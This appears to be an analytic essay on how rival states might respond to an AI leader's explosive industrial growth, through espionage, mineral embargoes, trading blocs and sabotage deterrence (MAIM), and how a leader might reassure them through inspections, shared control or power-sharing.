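A rival that fears being outgrown has options between accepting it and risking nuclear war. It can steal the leader's technology, speed up its own automation, withhold minerals, build a trading bloc, or sabotage AI projects and factories. These measures work mainly by shortening the leader's head start. If output doubles every year once a country has automated, each year cut from that head start halves the ratio of the leader's final output to the rival's.

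### Stealing technology and catching up

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and historians often estimate that its spies saved it a year or two. If spying saved a rival that much time during an industrial explosion, the leader's final advantage would be two to four times smaller. AI may be easier to steal than a bomb design because a trained model is a file of numbers that a thief can copy. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, judged in April 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. But a stolen model needs chips to run on and factories to direct, so the rival could close the gap in AI and still need years to build them.

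A rival that expects to copy the leader has little reason to attack it. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, makes this point in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first if it thought it could put the technology to better use. It would then prioritise espionage, and attacking American laboratories would destroy the technology it hoped to steal.

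Russia has less to gain from waiting. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a state with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing its rivals' best models or disrupting their work. The leader therefore has to guard its technology to widen the gap, but perfect security would leave its rivals with only the more dangerous options.

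A crash programme could also help a rival catch up, especially if its government can hold down consumption. By Binder's figures, an automated economy that runs day and night doubles every 2.2 years, or every 1.2 years if it reinvests everything. A rival that started with a tenth of the leader's output and reinvested nearly everything would match the leader in just under nine years, provided it had already automated with machines as good as the leader's. But its output would have to double seven times, which is more than American land would allow, so a rival with no more land than the United States might run out of room first.

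### Withholding minerals

In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which was widely seen as retaliation for tighter American restrictions on chip technology. China supplied 99 per cent of the world's gallium that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. It also refined 91 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets, according to an International Energy Agency figure cited in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Electric motors often contain such magnets, so an economy that builds robots would need a great many.

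In October 2025 Beijing went much further, introducing rules that covered any technology in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. President Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. Within about a month, the two governments agreed to a truce, and China suspended the rules for a year. In return, the United States reportedly delayed a rule extending its export controls to the half-owned subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, according to the law firm Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025).

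This is good evidence that a rival can make a leader loosen its hold on technology without any military threat. The concession was limited, though, since Trump still refused to sell China the latest Blackwell chips. China can also restart its own controls quickly. In November 2026 it extended the pause on the rare-earth rules only until 10 January, when the trade truce expires, and the pause on the gallium ban until 27 January. The analyst Bonnie Glaser points out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that exporters still need licences and that China still forbids sales to American military users.

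An embargo would do the most damage early in an industrial explosion. Judging by Binder's figures, doing without rivals' minerals would slow a mature automated economy only a little, but those figures exclude the time needed to open mines and refineries. In 2025, new Western supplies still looked years away. If an embargo delayed the leader's first robot factories by a year, the leader would lose a whole doubling.

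A rival's threat to withhold minerals would weaken as the leader built its own supply. China mines 60 per cent of magnet rare earths and refines a much larger share, but an automated economy could build refineries at home. Each new round of export controls gives the leader more reason to build them. A rival would therefore do best to bargain with its minerals before the leader has automated, though at that point the rival may not yet know how far behind it will fall.

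### A rival trading bloc

A coalition against the leader could slow it down without matching its technology. The American-led bloc that Davidson describes has just over half of world output, so it would lose its majority if a rival persuaded either Canada or Australia to trade freely with both sides. The rival could offer these countries what the leader withholds, such as robots and the knowledge to make them.

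The political scientist Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states form alliances against the most threatening state rather than the most powerful one. They judge the threat by the state's size, how close it is, what its forces can do and what it seems to intend. This would explain why Western Europe and Japan sided with the United States during the Cold War, although the United States was richer than the Soviet Union. A country with an AI lead that only built factories at home might provoke little opposition, but its allies could become nervous if it kept the best technology from them too.

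A rival coalition would have to form early. Once the leader produced most of the world's output, other countries would gain more from trading with it than with each other, and any of them could get favorable terms for defecting. A bloc of states that lack the best technology may also fall behind together, as the Soviet Union and its allies did.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Sabotage is the most aggressive of these options. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) that the threat of sabotage would deter states from trying to dominate others through AI. They called this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

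The argument starts from AI systems that do AI research without human help. The first state to build them might turn a lead of months into a permanent one, and it could then develop weapons that overcame nuclear deterrence. Russia and China would not be satisfied by any promise to use such power peacefully. But the project would depend on data centres worth billions of dollars, which are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Rivals could spy on these sites and disrupt them, first covertly and then, if necessary, by physical attack. A government that expected this would hesitate to start the project.

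Under MAIM, states threaten to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack, so the analogy with nuclear deterrence is loose. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. They want governments to agree on thresholds and inspections, and to set out increasingly severe responses in advance.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

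Several critics doubt that sabotage could stop a determined state. Wildeford and Delaney note that the victim could rebuild a damaged data centre, move the work elsewhere or spread it over many sites. AI progress is also hard to observe, an obstacle Arnold discusses in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

Even the threat of effective sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing AI. Mueller and two RAND colleagues argue that a state would lose its AI project if it gave in to the threat, and would lose roughly the same if it ignored the threat and was attacked. Suppose a project costs $1 trillion and would be worth $10 trillion if it succeeded. If sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project, going ahead still returns $2 trillion on average. Sabotage would need a more than 90 per cent chance of working to make the project a bad investment.

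Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even if the project continues, because it pushes the leader away from the riskiest methods and slows it down by making it spend money on protection. If the leader ignores repeated warnings, its rivals also learn that its intentions are hostile. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but it is a weaker claim than saying the threat will deter states from seeking dominance at all.

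The two sides also disagree about how quickly automated research could produce superintelligence. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, argues that it could take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections are for months or years. If Abecassis is right, rivals would have to act before automated research began, on much weaker evidence of danger.

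### Would it lead to escalation?

A threat of sabotage might fail because the country leading in AI can threaten something worse in return. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to nuclear retaliation, in which case the Americans would have little reason to fear sabotage.

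Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous even if no one had proposed MAIM. They argue that states would already want to sabotage each other's projects, and that agreed warnings and limits would make them less likely to panic. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly agrees, finding that the risk of escalation rises both in a race and under deterrence that slows AI development. It adds that such deterrence would probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would keep changing what states had to monitor.

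RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose nearly the opposite approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They recommend making America's AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would achieve little. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that hardening AI projects against sabotage could look like a drastic escalation. The disagreement is partly about the rival's motives. A rival that fears being dominated will see a leader that makes itself harder to stop as more dangerous, but one that is only looking for an easy target may leave a well-protected one alone.

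### From data centres to factories

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) was designed for sabotaging a few huge data centres, but explosive industrial growth would give saboteurs far more to attack. If the leader's output doubled every year, it could replace the loss of a tenth of its factories in about eight weeks. To hold the leader's growth down to 3 per cent a year, a rival would have to destroy nearly half of the leader's industry every year.

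A widely spread industry can still have weak points. Thousands of factories might depend on the same chip plants, or on one AI model running in a handful of data centres. Damage to any of these could stop far more production than the loss of an ordinary factory. The leader could reduce the danger by keeping spare parts and running several different models, though with some loss of efficiency. Until then, sabotage might work almost as well against an automated economy as against an AI laboratory.

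Sabotage would also be harder to justify. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state seeking total dominance through superintelligence could be committing an act of war, so disrupting its project is self-defence. That argument is much weaker against a country making tractors and solar panels on its own land. Other governments would probably see the saboteur as the aggressor, which could push them towards the leader's bloc.

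All this gives a rival a reason to act early, while the leader still depends on a few sites. But that is also when the rival knows least about whether the leader will pull ahead and what the leader would do afterward.

### How an arsenal protects a saboteur

A non-nuclear state that sabotaged the leader's chip plants would risk invasion. A nuclear-armed saboteur would be much safer, and James Fearon argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that AGI will not change this. A nuclear-armed state losing a conventional war can keep raising the risk of nuclear war, so its opponent has to limit its aims.

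Political scientists call the general problem the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to use lower-level violence. In July 2024 incendiary parcels caught fire at courier depots in Germany and Britain. Western officials blamed Russian military intelligence, but their governments did not retaliate with force. The parcels did little damage, so Russia's arsenal was not the only reason for restraint.

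The protection is also incomplete. India held back after gunmen from a Pakistan-based group killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008, but it bombed targets in Pakistan after later attacks in 2019 and 2025. The Indian government had apparently decided that it could punish Pakistan without provoking a nuclear response.

The difference in size would make it hard for an AI leader to choose a suitable punishment. Mueller compares a state losing the AI race to a chess player who would gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen. If each side wrecked one of the other's data centres, the leader would lose more, so a threat to respond in kind would not deter the rival. But a response that did as much damage as the leader had suffered could be enormous. If the leader's industry were 50 times the size of the rival's, destroying 2 per cent of it would do as much damage as destroying all of the rival's. Retaliation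 on that scale would threaten the rival regime's survival and could therefore provoke nuclear use.

Small attacks are safest for the rival, because the leader may not be able to prove who carried them out and would have little reason to go to war over them. But they also slow the leader's growth the least. An attack large enough to delay the leader by a year would be much harder to deny and much more likely to bring serious retaliation.

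### How a crisis could become nuclear

Sabotage could lead to a nuclear crisis even if nobody had threatened war over the leader's growth. Suppose a rival covertly damages several of the leader's chip plants. The leader's government is fairly sure who did it and feels it must respond, so it disables the military communications network it believes the saboteurs used, which also carries orders to some of the rival's missile forces.

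The rival can't tell whether this is punishment for the sabotage or the first step in an attempt to disarm it. It sends its mobile missiles out of their bases and lets local commanders launch if they lose contact with the capital. The leader sees the missiles move and puts its own forces on alert. The dispute has now largely shifted from the chip plants to the survival of the rival's deterrent. If the rival is Russia, the leader may already have met one of the conditions for nuclear use in Russia's published doctrine, which covers attacks that would disrupt its nuclear forces.

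This sequence is not inevitable. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, and he expects leaders to avoid large risks that they recognise. The rival could warn the leading state about the shared network, or the leading state could choose another target. He worries more about limited attacks, which can look easy and safe to the government that orders them but still grow into a larger war.

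A leader whose industry was already large and dispersed could rebuild instead of retaliating. Losing eight weeks of growth would be a small sacrifice to avoid a nuclear crisis, although repeated attacks would make restraint harder to justify at home. The choice would be much harder early on, when losing a few chip plants could erase most of the leader's head start.

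## Could the leader reassure its rivals?

The leader could try to assure a rival that it would keep its territory, its government and some say over the future. A rival that believed this would have little reason to sabotage the leader's factories or risk nuclear war over them. But because of the commitment problem, a promise made while the rival is still dangerous means little unless the leader would still keep it after becoming much stronger.

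### What makes reassurance believable

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) how states that only want to be safe can still frighten one another. Much of what makes one state safer, such as a bigger army, makes its neighbours less safe. The problem is mildest when defending is easier than attacking and each side can tell the other's defensive measures from offensive ones. A state that only wants safety can then build forts, and its neighbours can see that the forts can't be used to invade them.

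An automated economy makes the two hard to tell apart, because the same factory could make tractors or drones. Nuclear weapons also reverse the usual meaning of defence. Jervis counted anything that protects a country's cities as offensive, because a government whose people were safe from retaliation could attack freely. That includes shelters and missile shields. If a leader built shelters for its whole population as a precaution, its rival might see them as preparations for a first strike.

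Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) argues that a state can show it isn't hostile only by making gestures that a hostile state would refuse to make. In one of Kydd's examples, Gorbachev's missile treaty and troop cuts reassured Western governments because a Soviet leader who still hoped to expand would have kept the missiles and troops.

Suppose any leader gains 5 from being trusted, because trust avoids a crisis. By giving up a missile shield, a leader that only wants to grow would lose 2, but one that plans to disarm its rival would lose 20, since its plan depends on the shield. Only the peaceful leader would give it up, so the rival could tell which type it faces. If the leader instead made a payment that meant a loss of 2 for either type, the rival would learn nothing, because both types would pay. Growth makes this problem worse, because a gift of $1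 trillion, about 3 per cent of American output today, would be 0.003 per cent after a thousandfold rise.

### Leaving the rival's deterrent alone

The leader could promise not to threaten the rival's second-strike capability. It would keep underwater sensors away from the rival's submarines and limit the accurate missiles that could destroy launchers on land. None of this would slow the leader's growth, but its cities would stay at risk indefinitely. The rival could count missiles and might find sensors, but it could hardly check a promise not to write software that finds mobile launchers in satellite images.

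The leader could also let the rival strengthen its own forces. This is easier to believe because it depends less on what the leader does later. Washington currently leans toward limiting China's forces instead. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, reports that the Pentagon expects China to approach 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, and that American officials want China in a treaty to replace New START. But a rival needs more warheads if a smaller share would survive an attack. To be left with 50, it needs 250 if one in five survives and 1,000 if one in twenty does. A cap that looked generous before an industrial explosion could therefore alarm the rival during it, if the leader became able to destroy more of the rival's warheads.

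Limits on missile defence would be a better signal in Kydd's sense, since they would hurt a hostile leader most. They would also leave the leader open to small arsenals such as North Korea's. Inspectors could check compliance by opening a small random sample of satellites before launch. Suppose the leader hid 1,600 interceptors, roughly what it would need against a single North Korean missile, among a million data-centre satellites. If inspectors opened 1 per cent of the satellites, their chance of missing every interceptor would be about one in ten million. If they opened one in a thousand, they would still find at least one interceptor four times out of five. This assumes that inspectors had access to every launch and could recognise an interceptor.

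The limits would become less reassuring as the leader's industry grew. If a shield takes three years to build with today's industry, a leader with 36 times as much might in principle build it in a month. Testing would take longer than a month, but a treaty that either side could leave on six months' notice might still give the rival too little time to respond. A larger arsenal would still protect the rival, at least for a while.

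### Sharing wealth and sharing power

A leader that had become a thousand times richer could easily afford to pay a rival. The rival could confirm that the money arrived, but perhaps not that it was the agreed share, since the leader might hide some of its output. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists benefit sharing among the ways to reduce racing between nations, but only as a "soft" commitment, because binding commitments are probably technically infeasible.

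A rival would be safer with assets it physically held. A robot factory on the rival's soil would keep working if the leader stopped paying, but a factory that could copy itself would also give away the leader's most important technology. The leader would give up little by granting a rival title to a tenth of the asteroids, but the title would be useless without the machines to mine them.

In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt argues that agreements should share power as well as benefits, because many people and institutions value power for its own sake. Voters sometimes do too. Before Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the Treasury forecast that leaving would cost the average household £4,300 a year. Leave won anyway, and in one large poll about half of Leave voters said their main reason was that decisions about Britain should be taken in Britain. Many of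 them didn't believe the forecast, so the vote is imperfect evidence that people will pay for sovereignty.

Even a government that cared only about wealth would want some power, to make sure it kept getting paid. A dictator would also want power because payments to his country wouldn't protect him from a leader that wanted him gone.

Formal power can outlast economic strength. Russia inherited the Soviet Union's veto in the UN Security Council in 1991 and still has it, although its economy is a small fraction of America's. But the veto didn't stop NATO from bombing Yugoslavia in 1999 or the United States from invading Iraq in 2003. A rival with a seat on a body that governed space industry might likewise be able to withhold approval but not stop the leader from going ahead.

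### Giving rivals the leader's AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international body that would develop advanced AI or provide access to it. The paper also speculates that a neutral coalition with its own technology could make falling behind less serious for any one state. The idea is promising for middle powers, but Russia or China would want to know who could switch the systems off.

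A leader can easily withdraw rented access to its AI models. In June 2026 the United States suspended foreigners' use of two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable 5, and restored it some weeks later, according to World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*. A rival that ran its factories on such models would depend on the leader more than before, and might suspect that the models secretly served the leader. Running a copy of the model on its own chips would remove the worry about dependence, and would reduce the suspicion if the rival could examine the copy well enough.

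Giving a rival a copy of its AI would be a strong reassurance because the leader couldn't take the copy back, but sharing could also stop the leader from outgrowing that rival. If the two started level and the leader's output doubled every year for three years before it shared everything, it would keep an eightfold advantage, or 89 per cent of their combined output. That is short of the 99 per cent that Forethought uses as its threshold for outgrowing.

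Secrecy protects the lead but makes it more frightening, because a rival that can't see inside a factory has to guess what the factory makes. The leader could reduce this problem by hiding how its machines work while revealing how many it has and what they do. Cotton-Barratt similarly distinguishes spying that shows how advanced a country is from spying that steals what it has. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in their 1972 arms treaties by agreeing not to interfere with the satellites each used to check on the other. Openness wouldn't always calm a rival, though, because it might reveal that the gap was even wider than the rival had feared.

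### Slower growth

The leader could give a rival more time by growing more slowly. If the leader's output doubled every three years instead of every year, it would need more than 11 years, rather than three and a half, to go from parity to ten times the output of a rival growing by 3 per cent a year. The rival might have automated by then. It could use satellite images of power stations and solar farms to check roughly whether the leader was keeping to the slower pace, but the leader could speed up again whenever it liked.

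Cotton-Barratt thinks a lasting slowdown in AI would help but finds it hard to name actions that would produce one. He is more wary of temporary pauses because progress could be more explosive afterwards, especially if some states kept working in secret. A well-timed pause might still help if governments used it to reach a common understanding of their position.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more optimistic about mutual restraint. It argues that states racing to build superintelligence face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it could be sure the others would too. This is because a race could bring war, loss of control over the AI, and a concentration of power that destroyed the institutions a democracy was trying to protect. If governments accept these reasons, inspections might be enough to stop the race. But if a leader would rather outgrow its rivals than slow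 down alongside them, proof that they were holding back would only encourage it to go faster.

### Shared control of key systems

Two governments could also jointly own an AI system, perhaps the one that ran space industry or directed missile defences. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests designing systems that incorporate the beliefs and values of several users, so that no one has to be first to build a system to have a say in its use. The leader would lose the freedom to act alone, and the rival would have to verify that the system followed joint instructions.

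Agreeing on those instructions could be hard. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) warns that if two nations can't agree on what a joint system should do, each may prefer to build its own. It also shows that an efficient arrangement between parties with different beliefs should give more weight over time to whoever predicted events better. Suppose two countries start with equal weight, and the first puts the chance of some event at 80 per cent and the second at 40. If the event happens, the first country's goals count twice as much as the second's from then on. Both might accept these terms, because each expects to be right. But a leader with better AI would probably forecast better, so control could shift towards it without anyone breaking the agreement.

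Joint control lasts longest when neither side can manage alone. On the International Space Station, Russia has provided most of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit, while American solar panels supply most of the power. The two countries kept running it together after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A leader would have much less reason to stay in a joint arrangement if its robots could quickly build a replacement for anything its partner supplied.

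### Could AI check or enforce a treaty?

AI might make some of these agreements easier to verify. The AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest for AI projects could also search satellites for interceptors without revealing anything else they saw. This would ease the conflict between openness and secrecy. Cotton-Barratt counts AI-mediated arms inspections and automated negotiation among the most promising uses of AI for preventing war. *TASRA* (2023) describes a simple automated negotiator, an AI assistant that can offer two people the same contract at once. The contract takes effect only if both accept.

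Enforcement is harder. Cotton-Barratt imagines an AI arbiter that both sides understand and trust, with enough authority to punish violations. It would need to control something the leader couldn't replace, such as the chips that ran its factories. A leader that could build new chips in secret might escape that control. The rival would also have to trust the arbiter's makers. A country several years behind in AI could easily miss a hidden loyalty in a system built by the country ahead. The two countries might do better with an older, simpler system that both could examine, even if it was a less capable judge.

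*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also points out that states have selfish reasons to adopt AI. The same systems that could monitor an agreement might help one side gain an advantage or make conflicts spread faster.

Trust in such tools would take time to develop. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to ban underground nuclear tests, partly because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept only three. The two countries didn't agree to regular inspections of each other's missile sites until 1987. Cotton-Barratt expects the risk of war to rise before strong, trusted AI tools are ready, though he thinks work on them now could shorten the dangerous period.

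Role-playing exercises provide some evidence for starting early. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that players often broke hastily drafted agreements, sometimes ending the game in cyber or military conflict. The best chances of success came from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and then agreeing treaties with robust verification. Players risk nothing real, so governments might be more careful or find it even harder to agree.

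### What the United States and China are discussing

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, but mostly about accidents. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes announcements from both sides that are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

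Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, outlined the agenda on 10 November. It covers testing advanced models before release, keeping humans in control and having each side warn the other of serious incidents. He made no commitment to limit AI, and VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet. The next round of talks was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News.

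Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the two countries to set up a system for reporting AI incidents but not to share technology, which President Trump opposes. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. That belief probably also makes China less afraid of being outgrown, so the two sides may have the most trouble agreeing while the danger is lowest.

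Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's account mentioned human control but no military limits. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding. It is a little broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

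The same day, Trump, Xi and Putin declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports no plans for arms-control talks. A limit on interceptors would have reassured a rival worried about its deterrent far more.

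The agenda covers economic balance only in the sense of trade. Bessent wants a balanced and reciprocal relationship and complains about the American trade deficit, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. A new Board of Trade is working on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods in each direction, roughly a thousandth of American annual output. The dialogue's phrase "risks and benefits" could cover what would happen if AI made one economy many times larger than the other, but neither government has announced that as a topic.

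Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, with trade, AI regulation and Taiwan reportedly on the agenda. China has also begun to guard its own technology. From 29 December, exporters will need permission to sell certain walking robots and their key parts and software abroad, according to the German investor report *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026). Unitree, one of the companies affected, earns more than 40 per cent of its revenue outside China. If the United States stays ahead in AI models while China does well in robots, each has something the other needs for an industrial explosion. They could trade one for the other, but only until either country had both.
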